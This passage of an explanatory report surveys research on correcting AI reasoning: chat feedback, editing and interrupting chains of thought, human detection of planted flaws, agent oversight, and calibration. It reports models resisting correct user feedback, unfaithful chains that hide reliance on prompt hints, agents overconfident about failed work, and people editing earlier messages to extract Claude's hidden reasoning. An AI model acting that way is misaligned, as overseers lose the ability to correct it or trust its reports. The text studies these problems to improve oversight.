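The first two options require access to the raw chain of thought, which the makers of the most capable models keep hidden. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, no setting returns Claude's raw chain. The newest models return an empty field by default or, on request, a summary written by a different model. The original is encrypted, and developers can't edit it when they send it back for a later turn. Claude 4.6 and later models also reject requests in which the developer has written the start of the model's reply.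 OpenAI returns reasoning only in a form that developers can't read.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no such barrier. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives instructions for passing on the raw chains of its open models. Most experiments on editing and interrupting reasoning therefore use open models, and their results may not hold for the leading closed ones.

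Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a newer check that affects restarts. It applies to all developer accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and to new accounts on several other models. If a developer changes a message that came before a block of hidden reasoning, the request fails unless the developer agrees to discard that reasoning. Anthropic introduced the check because people had edited earlier messages to make Claude print its hidden reasoning, which they could use to train other models.

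A person using a closed model can still reply in chat, or open a new conversation with the question and a corrected solution. Either way, the person corrects the solution in the model's answer, or a summary, rather than the chain of thought that produced it. When working as agents, some Claude models also write a short note between actions about what they have found and what they will do next, so a person can object before the work goes much further.

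### Replies in chat

A person can correct a model by replying in the chat on every product, but models don't make full use of these replies. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), a model that could see the right answers wrote feedback for other models, which then tried again several times.

The models' accuracy levelled off below what they would have reached by using all of the feedback. For the strongest model, Claude 3.7 with reasoning switched on, resistance to the feedback explained most of the remaining errors, and poor feedback explained fewer.

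*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports higher rates and compares them with second tries made without feedback. On answers that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, a large model fixed the problem 95.6% of the time with feedback and 86.3% without it. A small model fixed it 77.9% of the time with feedback and 42.7% without. On more natural data, feedback raised the large model's rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. The large model's 95.6% follow rate on corrupted answers overstates what the person contributed, because a second try without feedback would usually have been enough.

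Correcting a mistake in a reply also leaves it in the text the model reads. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models as agents and found that a record of a failed command made all of them more likely to write the same command again. Their preferred next action was an exact copy of the failed command in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the command, whatever the error message said. Larger models may be less prone to this, but the result is a reason to delete a wrong line instead of writing a correction below it.

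### Editing the chain and starting again

Deep Interaction, the method that Zhou and colleagues developed, removes the wrong text before the model tries again:

1. The person edits the model's reasoning directly, as in the revision mode of a word processor.
2. A program compares the two versions and splits the chain into the parts before, at and after the edit.
3. The program trims filler from the first part and masks its numbers, puts the edit between double asterisks, and deletes the last part except for any headings.
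4. A language model rewrites the result as a short prompt, which goes back to the first model with the original question.

In the egg problem, the prompt would keep the plan of counting the eggs left each day, stress that 13 × 2 = 26, and leave out the line that ends in $175. The prompt is rewritten because a model given nearly the same text as before tends to continue it in the same way and repeat the mistake.

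The table compares this method with chat replies after one round of correction. The last two columns are calculated from the published pass rates. STEM20K is a set of 20,000 hard science and mathematics questions that the researchers collected, and Gaokao-MM contains questions with images from Chinese university entrance exams.

| Test set | Right before correction | Wrong answers repaired by a chat reply | Wrong answers repaired by Deep Interaction |
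|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 89% | 48% | 73% |
| Gaokao-MM | 68% | 40% | 59% |
| STEM20K | 54% | 24% | 45% |

The source of the corrections had the reference solutions, so these percentages are close to the rate at which the model follows a correct correction. If we use the STEM20K figures in the first section's example, with the model wrong 20% of the time, the value at which asking becomes worthwhile rises from $31 to about $74 for an edit and about $211 for a chat reply.

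Zhou and colleagues report a relative gain of over 25% in correction success. This gain comes partly from the correction rate, or how often the model gets the targeted step right. On STEM20K, this rate rose from 55% to 72% in mathematics and from 49% to 71% in chemistry. The relative gains were smaller with other models, at 14% to 18% for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7, and only 2% for a small Qwen model.

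The edit alone may not explain the gain. On Gaokao-MM, replacing the edit with three rounds of chat history lowered the correction rate by 11%, while keeping the edit but skipping the text processing lowered it by 23%. With another method, where the user steps in during the reasoning, 96.1% of answers were correct after five rounds, compared with 96.8% for the editing method.

The saving of about 40% in tokens is relative to a chat that resends its whole history each time, and it counts only questions the model got right within the allowed rounds. The saving would be smaller relative to a chat that shortened its history.

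Most of the corrections came from QAgent, a program in which a language model compares each answer with the reference solution and writes feedback. People checked all the ScienceQA results and a sample of 100 questions in each STEM20K subject, where QAgent caught 90% to 96% of the errors they had found. That supports using QAgent to mark answers, but it is weaker evidence that QAgent corrects them as a person would.

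The researchers compared QAgent with students on 200 hard problems. Over four rounds, QAgent's running totals of solved problems were 0, 50, 100 and 150, and the students' were 10, 58, 112 and 172. QAgent's totals rise so evenly that the researchers may have chosen the problems by the round in which it solved them, which would make its agreement with the students less informative. Real users also lack a reference solution, so the rates at which they find and fix errors would lower these results further.

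### Interrupting a model as it reasons

Deep Interaction waits for a complete response, but a person who spots a mistake early may want to step in before then. Wu and colleagues tested corrections made during reasoning. They changed the details of mathematics and programming problems, let a model start on the changed version, and inserted the true details after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its usual reasoning. In one problem, the top pupils from four school grades visit an escape room in 45-minute groups. The model starts with 12 pupils per grade and groups of 6, for which the answer is 360 minutes. The update changes this to 10 pupils per grade and groups of 8, for which the answer is 225 minutes.

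Later updates generally did more damage, up to the 60% loss mentioned in the first section. When the update came 30% of the way through, about 80% of the resulting errors involved what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model doubts the new information and continues its old reasoning. In one example, the model read that a score ranged from 1 to y, went back to the original question, found a range from 0 to y, and began to express doubt. The researchers had instructed the model to expect updates. GPT-5 classified the errors, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 50.

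The update worked better with a short added statement, written as if by the model, that the update really came from the user and that the reasoning had to change. This statement removed the loss of accuracy on the two easier mathematics sets and reduced it on competition mathematics and programming. Putting the update in a new user message worked slightly less well than adding the statement, but better than inserting the update alone. On the easier problems, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters lost up to 75% of its accuracy, while versions with 8 and 32 billion kept theirs.

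These updates changed the question, so they are closer to clarifications than to step corrections. A correction such as 13 × 2 = 26 agrees with the question and contradicts only the model's own work, so the model should be more likely to follow it, though Wu and colleagues didn't test that case.

Continuing after an update usually took fewer tokens than starting again, but the saving is small compared with the cost of the person's time. At the prices given earlier, 5,000 tokens of reasoning cost 20 cents on the most expensive models, while three minutes of the person's attention cost $3. If continuing noticeably lowers the chance of a right answer, restarting with the corrected question is better, unless the wait matters more than the money.

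### Planted errors and real corrections

Models do much better at ignoring bad text in their own chains. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took problems that nine open-weight models had all solved, cut each model's chain at five points, and made one of seven changes:

- two harmless ones, which added a correct step from another model or paraphrased the chain so far;
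- two kinds of noise, which were random characters and an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia;
- three misleading ones, which added a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or the start of a chain on another topic.

Each model then continued eight times from the changed chain, and the researchers counted it as robust on a problem if at least five of the continuations reached the right answer. When they cut the chain 30% of the way through, the smallest model was robust on 65% of problems, an 8-billion-parameter model on 94% and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ on 99%. The two strongest models were robust on more than 99% of problems even after five successive wrong steps with reasoning between them.

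Recovery usually began with a sentence of doubt, such as one starting with "Wait". About 15% of sentences in undisturbed chains expressed doubt. That share jumped after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. Recovery also made the chain longer, by 9% to 32% after a wrong step in eight of the nine models, and by more than 50% after the Wikipedia paragraph in all nine.

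Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed hedges and self-checks, cut the share of sentences expressing doubt to about 8%, and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although the content stayed the same. A person who rewrites a chain in confident prose may therefore make the model less likely to catch its next mistake. Deep Interaction, which treats phrases such as "check" as filler, could have the same effect, though it uses the edited chain as a prompt instead of having the model continue it.

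Rechecking inserted steps protects a model from planted errors, but it could also lead the model to reject a person's correction. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a correct step, one model responded with "Wait", then checked the step and accepted it. It might have rejected the step if its own calculation had disagreed. A correction of a careless slip should pass this check, because the model will usually get the sum right the second time. But if the model has learned a false fact, its check will repeat that fact, and it may discard the correction. The model would then follow corrections least often for the repeated mistakes that voting can't remove, where a person's help is most needed.

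The experiment can't show how often the model follows a corrected step, because every chain in it came from a problem the model could already solve. Measuring this would require inserting correct steps into chains that would otherwise end in a wrong answer.

The doubt seems to be a reaction to text that looks out of place, since models are poor at recognising that their reasoning has been edited. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four large open models. They detected changes only slightly more often than chance when warned that someone might have changed their reasoning, and no more often than chance without a warning. When told that a step had been altered and asked which one, they found 42.5% to 89.5% of irrelevant insertions but only a few per cent of paraphrased or deleted steps. A small edit that fits its surroundings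 will probably go unnoticed, but it also gives the model no sign that a person has checked it.

Whether a more sceptical model is better depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures again, that scepticism lowers the follow rate from 0.9 to 0.6 but also undoes three-quarters of the reviewer's mistaken edits, lowering d from 0.02 to 0.005. On 1,000 problems with an error rate of 20%, the net gain from asking drops from about 97 right answers to 72. At an error rate of 5%, it rises from about 9 to 14. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model which follows edits closely may also follow a wrong one and invent reasons for it.

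Developers may be able to train models to follow edits better. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), an editor replaces a few characters at the point where the model's reasoning first breaks an instruction, such as to reason in Chinese, and the model continues from there. The editor repeats this until the model complies, and the developer then trains the model on the replacements, which average less than two tokens each. The method is for instructions about how to reason, and has not yet been shown to make models follow corrections of fact.

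### Steps that do no work

So far we have assumed that the answer depends on the step the person corrects. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if the written steps reflect the process that produces the answer. An unfaithful chain can look sensible even though something else determines the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning models often based an answer on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. Correcting the stated reasons in such a chain would not address the model's use of the hint.

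To measure the effect of individual steps, Du and colleagues had a model continue its reasoning 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, then compared how often it reached its original final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in similar words, that it might have made an error. The first step had no effect, but the second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised that rate from about 52% to 94%. Steps with a clear effect were fairly rare, and language models that read the reasoning were far from reliable at identifying them.

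Many of the idle steps come after the model has settled on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off chains of reasoning after each sentence and made three open models answer immediately. The models' confidence in the final answer typically jumped at a single sentence, which the paper calls the commitment boundary. It came after 13–23% of the chain in a Gemma model and 43–68% in GPT-OSS-20B. The models often went on to question and recheck their answers, but this had almost no effect on the final answer.

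To test the boundary, the researchers changed 20% of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's chains for competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after it. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the chains with early changes stopped at the boundary, while those with late changes kept all the earlier reasoning intact. But a person who edits only a late step also leaves the earlier reasoning intact.

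Changing an important step may not change the answer if other steps repeat the same information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that when researchers altered only one important step in a chain, the model could often recover the correct answer from other steps. The same redundancy can preserve a wrong answer. If a long version of the egg chain gives the daily income as $25 in three places and a person corrects only one, the other two still lead to $175.

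An edit is most likely to work if the person corrects the earliest wrong line, deletes everything after it and has the model reason again. A closed model writes its visible solution after its hidden reasoning, so changing a line of the solution can't affect the answer unless the model starts again.

Some wrong answers have no single step to correct. In a small Qwen model with reasoning switched on, Du and colleagues found that 59% of wrong answers developed gradually over many steps, and only 24% mainly through one sudden change. With reasoning switched off, sudden changes were more common than gradual ones. If larger reasoning models behave the same way, a person reading their chains will often have to correct a line of argument instead of a single step.

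## Whether people find the wrong step

People are good at noticing mistakes in simple material. When Tyen and colleagues had untrained annotators mark the first mistake in PaLM 2's chains of thought for puzzles, the annotators agreed almost perfectly. But marking mistakes was their whole job, and the puzzles had fixed rules. People who just want an answer probably read a chain of thought less closely, and they often have no fixed rules to check it against.

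### Planted flaws

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted flaws in chains of thought and asked 800 paid online workers whether they saw an error. Each chain judged whether an action, shown in a picture with a short description, was morally acceptable. The researchers left some chains sound and gave others one of three flaws:

- **Omission:** they removed a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
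- **Contradiction:** they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with the rest of the chain.
- **Hallucination:** they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

Half of the chains ended in the verdict that matched the scenario's original label, and the rest ended in the opposite verdict. Each participant read one chain, said whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. The table shows the share of participants who reported an error.

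| Chain | All verdicts | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Some of the correct reports must be luck, because 15.5% of readers reported an error where the researchers had planted none. If readers who miss a flaw report an error at the same rate, only about 28% noticed the omissions, 63% the contradictions and 60% the hallucinations. Readers also didn't have to say where the error was, so even these figures may overstate how often they found it.

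To find an omission, the reader has to know what should have been there, whereas a contradiction or an invented detail is visible on the page. Readers may fill the gap without noticing, as people do in conversation when a speaker skips something obvious. Some may have noticed the missing step but thought it too obvious for its absence to count as an error. If so, the omission figure makes readers seem worse at noticing omissions than they are.

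Six models that answered the same question also missed omissions more often than contradictions. They caught 30–68% of the omissions and 70–94% of the contradictions. Omissions were also the most common flaw in the chains these models wrote. If 60% of flaws are omissions, the adjusted rates for human readers average about 42%, well below the 70% find rate in the first section's invented example.

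Telling a checker what to look for may help. When asked a general question about errors, a model caught 31% of the omissions. Given definitions of the three flaws, it caught 79% and flagged only 20% of the sound chains. When also told to look for a missing premise, it caught 90% but flagged half of the sound chains. Park and colleagues didn't try these instructions on people.

### Judging the reasoning by the answer

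Participants who agreed with a verdict tended to trust the system, whether or not its reasoning was sound. Those who missed a planted flaw rated their trust in the system at 3.12 on average, almost the same as readers of sound chains (3.23), while those who caught the flaw rated it at 1.99. Participants also reported fewer errors when they agreed with the verdict and when they trusted the system more.

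This pattern doesn't show that agreement makes people stop looking for errors. Participants answered the question about errors first, so finding an error may have lowered their agreement. Park and colleagues say they haven't shown which causes which.

The table offers better evidence because the researchers chose the verdicts. When a chain was sound, readers reported an error 4% of the time if the verdict was right and 27% of the time if it was wrong. Many readers apparently took an answer they disliked as a sign of bad reasoning. That may have been reasonable, since a chain that ends in a doubtful verdict can usually be criticized somewhere.

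For omissions, this extra suspicion explains the whole difference in reporting rates between right and wrong verdicts. After the same adjustment for lucky reports, readers noticed 28% of omissions when the verdict was right and 29% when it was wrong. For contradictions, the adjusted rate rose from 53% with a right verdict to 75% with a wrong one, so doubt about the answer helped readers find them.

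Such doubt is useful only if the reader can judge the answer without the chain. Most people have an opinion about whether an action is wrong, but on a hard calculation a wrong answer may look no more suspicious than a right one, in which case the find rate is probably closer to the lower figures. Confident wording lowers the find rate further. The share of readers who reported an error was 50.4% when the chain used words such as "might" and 40.5% when it used words such as "definitely", although agreement and trust hardly changed.

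### Checking an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies tested people on practical tasks, most of which had a checkable answer. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and shows the user a log of its steps with screenshots.

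In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser. The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. This is direct evidence on the fix rate, but three cases are too few to estimate it precisely. If people could fix such an error half the time, all three would still fail one time in eight. The invented fix rate of 0.9 looks too high for this kind of task, because at that rate all three would fail only one time in a thousand.

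These errors were harder to fix than an arithmetic mistake like 13 × 2 = 25, because the person had to find a missing fact. They also had to clarify the question, since the right answer depended on choices that nobody had made in advance. For example, ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted to use different prices, such as the average, the highest or the weekend price.

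Even participants who noticed a problem didn't always act on it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and thought that was probably good enough, which was sensible because a list of appetizers didn't warrant more time.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written answer with clickable evidence, and a "specification" that listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. People correctly judged 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the written evidence and 15 with the specification (counts calculated from the published percentages). The study tested each design on different tasks, so easier tasks may explain part of the difference.

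Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan can make the process look reasonable even if the agent carried out one step badly, and the flowchart showed the plan most prominently. Participants did best with the specification but took longest with it, at almost nine minutes a task compared with six and a half for the others.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

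For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full log and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Participants judged eight finished tasks, four with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the agent's answers in each set were wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread of individual results:

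**g = J × (new average − old average) / standard deviation**

The standard deviation measures how far individual results typically lie from their average. J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 229.6 seconds on average with the new display and 270.8 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds and J about 0.97, so g = 0.97 × (−41.2)/61.7 = −0.65.

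By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the times follow a bell curve, a g of −0.65 means that a randomly chosen time with the new display has about a 68% chance of being shorter than a randomly chosen time with the old display. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

| Measure | Old display | New display | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
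| Time for all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The last column gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Only the range for confidence excludes zero, and it barely does. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats each judgement as coming from a different person, when 12 people made all of them. The gain in speed may be real, but the headline figure covers only the errors that participants found. Over all answers, the new display saved 12 seconds.

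The accuracy result is compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the study can't show that the display makes no difference. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 would require roughly 200 participants.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that participants rejected with the old display. Participants who missed an error felt surer of themselves with the new display, and its checklist may have contributed to that confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick.

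These counts can replace some of the invented numbers in the break-even condition. The find rate was 54%, and participants rejected two of 48 right answers, or about 4%, which matches the 4% of false alarms on sound chains with right verdicts in the moral scenarios. A rejection spoils a right answer only if the person then changes it and the model goes along with the change. If every rejection did spoil the answer, and the fix and follow rates stayed at the invented 0.9, the value at which asking becomes worthwhile would rise from $31 to about $54 at an error rate of 20%, and from $78 to about $390 at 10%. Below about 8%, asking would do harm whatever the value.

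People could easily do worse outside these experiments. At least half of the answers or chains they checked contained an error, and people who see errors only occasionally may check less carefully. Participants also didn't have to check answers all day, which would probably tire them. They spent nearly four minutes on each answer, whereas the people who corrected short word problems for MCS took 30 to 45 seconds on the two sets discussed earlier.

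### Tools for editing and flagging steps

Several tools aim to make the steps easier to inspect and change. The simplest is *Co-CoT* (Yoo, 2025), a prompt for ordinary chat. The model numbers its steps and prompts the person for edits. If the person replaces a step, the model rewrites the later steps that depend on it and gives no final answer until the person approves the chain. Yoo's example is a conversation about treating minority dialects fairly, in which the user adds considerations to two steps but doesn't have to find a mistake.

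*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a tool that turns a model's chain of thought into a tree of topics. The user can edit, add or delete any branch, and the tool stops to ask a question where the model has assumed something about the user. Sixteen people tried it on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of ageing parents, and compared it with plain text that they could also edit. On a seven-point scale, their average rating for control was 4.2 with the plain text and 5.8 with Hippo. Ratings for awareness of the model's assumptions rose from 4.7 to 6.3, and for confidence in their decision from 5.1 to 6.1. The dilemmas had no right answers, so the study couldn't measure accuracy, and the agent study showed that confidence can rise when accuracy doesn't.

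The participants' behaviour is more useful here than their ratings. They answered when Hippo paused with a question, but rarely edited a step on their own. One participant said they knew they could edit the plain-text version, "but I don't know where to start."

Automatic flagging gives people a place to start. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool that looks up factual claims on the web and uses a logic program to test whether each step follows from the steps it relies on. It marks suspect steps in red and draws lines to the later steps that depend on them. In a test on 13 long chains with 1,171 checkable sentences, it caught an average of 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of its flags were correct. Asking GPT-5 about each sentence caught fewer errors (66%), but more of its flags were correct (43%).

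Chen and colleagues prefer to catch more errors even if that means more false alarms, because a person can check a flagged step faster than they can search a whole chain. False flags still take time to check, though, and a person who wrongly accepted one in ten of them would damage nearly two sound steps for every eight errors that ReasonDiag had caught. About 44% of the false alarms arose because the tool misjudged an early step and then flagged later ones that relied on it, so clearing the first flag can clear many others.

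Sixteen people also used ReasonDiag to diagnose two reasoning chains and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors. They had no other tool to compare it with, and the paper doesn't report how many errors they located correctly.

| Tool | How the person works with the steps | Evidence | Users' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-CoT | Requests edits in chat | One worked example | Not measured |
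| Hippo | Edits a tree and answers questions | Ratings by 16 people, compared with editable text | Not measured |
| ReasonDiag | Checks flagged steps | Accuracy of the flags on 13 chains; ratings by 16 people | Not reported |

### When teams beat the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared the accuracy of people and AI working together with that of each working alone. On average, the teams did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than the people alone (g = 0.64). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore misstate the result when they cite it as showing that teams do worse than "either alone".

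The outcome depended heavily on which partner was stronger. If the person was better alone, the team beat both partners (g = 0.46). If the AI was better alone, the team did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment that used the same design and equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
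| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time on both tasks. Working with people raised its accuracy by 17 points on the bird task, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 wrong answers, which means r was at least 63%. Accuracy fell by 4 points on the review task, so people must have changed at least 4 of every 73 right answers to wrong ones, which means d was above 5%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI.

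The type of work also mattered. Teams lost accuracy when they chose between set options (g = −0.27). The average was positive (0.19) when they created text, images or other content, but this was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's explanations or its stated confidence made no significant difference, which suggests that showing them the chain of thought may not be enough.

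In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. That resembles reviewing an answer more than correcting a step and letting the model continue, and few of the systems were language models. An update on generative AI by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern. Across 171 results, teams of people and AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35), but better than people working alone (g = 0.53). AI agents searched, read and extracted the data for the update, and the researchers checked only small samples.

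Teams in the update did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The comparison was exploratory, and the earlier analysis had only four results on the question, so the idea is promising but not established.

People and AI can also pool their separate judgements instead of one correcting the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because they made different errors, which cancelled out.

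### Tasks where the model is the better expert

On many expert tasks, the person checking a model may now be less accurate than the model, as the people who judged hotel reviews were. Professional training alone doesn't change this. The 106 experiments included doctors as well as online workers, and the type of participant made no significant difference to whether the person and the model together outperformed the better of the two working alone. Whether the person or the model was better at the specific task mattered much more.

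As the loan example showed, a person who is less reliable than the model shouldn't review every case and make the final decision. A specialist who is less reliable overall can still help with part of the task. A tax adviser may be slower and less accurate than the model at applying the rules, but may know that a client has sold a house. This division of labour seems to suit teams, and it gives the adviser a specific fact to check instead of asking them to look for any error.

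The specialist may also judge the model's hardest cases better than the model does. Suppose the model is right on 95% of all cases. The system picks out 5% of cases, and on those the model is right 50% of the time and the specialist 70%. If the specialist overrules the model only on those cases, overall accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. But if the system picks badly, so that the model would have been right on 80% of the chosen cases and the specialist is still right on 70%, overall accuracy falls to 94.5%.

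## Whether the system knows when it needs help

Having a specialist overrule a model on its hardest cases improves the results only if the system picks those cases well. To pick them, it has to estimate p, the chance that an answer would be wrong if nobody corrected it. Diversity entropy gives one estimate, but it fails when every sample repeats the same mistake. The system can also ask the model to estimate p, use the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer, or learn from past cases whether the model or the specialist tends to be right.

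A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure the mismatch, researchers group answers by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy. This is the expected calibration error:

**ECE = Σ (nₖ/N)·|accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|**

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated system scores zero.

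To decide when to ask for help, a system needs discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination means that wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. A model that gets 80% of problems right and reports 80% confidence every time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

### Moving the threshold

In selective prediction, a system answers alone when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains, which here means asking a person. In an invented example, a calibrated model answers 1,000 problems and gets 200 wrong. It is 95% confident on 500 of the problems, 80% on 200, 70% on 150 and 40% on 150. The last column of the table applies the break-even condition with the first section's values for r, d and c.

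| Ask if confidence is below | Requests | Errors the person never sees | Needless requests | Best if a right answer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 110 | 60 | $9 to $19 |
| 75% | 300 | 65 | 165 | $19 to $31 |
| 90% | 500 | 25 | 325 | $31 to $321 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 800 | over $321 |

Raising the threshold from 75% to 90% catches 40 more errors but adds 160 needless requests. No single threshold suits every job, so it has to be retuned for each task and cost, which Dong and colleagues object to. The break-even condition gives the right threshold directly, but only when the model's confidence is calibrated.

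### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest signal is the model's stated confidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second agent built on the same model estimate the chance that each of 100 software repairs would succeed, either before the work began or after reading the finished code. The last two columns give the chance that a randomly chosen successful repair received a higher estimate than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

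| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Across models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher. A rule that called a person whenever the estimate fell below 70% would have missed those failures.

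Reading the finished code seems to have made the estimates slightly worse, though with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of a successful repair because the task required knowing an exact setting in the Chromium browser. The reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82% after reading a plausible-looking repair, but the repair failed.

Doubts during the work were no more useful. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, but it fell slightly further on successful runs than on failed ones. An agent that asked for help when its confidence dropped would have interrupted successful runs at least as readily as failed ones.

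Simple rescaling can fix the average level of confidence, and it cut the calibration error for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.01. But it keeps the estimates in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs raised discrimination to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini, at roughly twice the cost per review, but didn't improve it for GPT.

### Confidence in a single step

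To direct a person to a faulty line, the system needs a confidence score for each step. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares three ways to get one:

- average the probabilities that the model gave to the words it wrote in that step;
- have the model rewrite the step several times and count how often it agrees with the original;
- read the model's internal state, and carry doubt about earlier steps forward to later ones.

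In the egg problem, the first two methods would probably give a high score to the last line, 7 × 25 = $175, because it follows from the line before. The third could lower its score, but only if the model had shown some uncertainty about 13 × 2 = 25.

Word probabilities measure how expected the text is, not whether it is true. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) points out that a flawed step can have a high probability and a correct but unusual step a low one. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), the calibration error of word probabilities rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. That study judged every step by whether the final answer was right, so it shows how well step confidence predicts the outcome but gives little evidence of whether the step itself was sound.

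Training can improve these signals. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to estimate its chance of solving a problem before it reasons, and then the chance that its particular answer is right. Separating the two estimates improved calibration, including on unfamiliar material. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) tested a training method on a small Llama model. Among the model's wrong answers, the method cut the share with high confidence throughout the calculations from 24% to 15%.

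### A guarantee from past cases

Conformal prediction turns even badly calibrated scores into a guarantee about how often a system will fail. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a method that lets a robot controlled by a language model decide when to ask for help. For example, if someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, the robot has to decide whether to ask which bowl they mean.

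1. The model writes four possible actions, and the program adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model's word probabilities give each option a score.
3. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

The cut-off comes from past scenarios in which people have marked the right option. Suppose there are 99 of them and the robot may fail 15% of the time. The program lists the score that the model gave to the right option in each scenario and takes the 15th lowest as the cut-off. In a new scenario of the same kind, the right option's score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 possible places in that list. Only 15 of those places are below the cut-off, so

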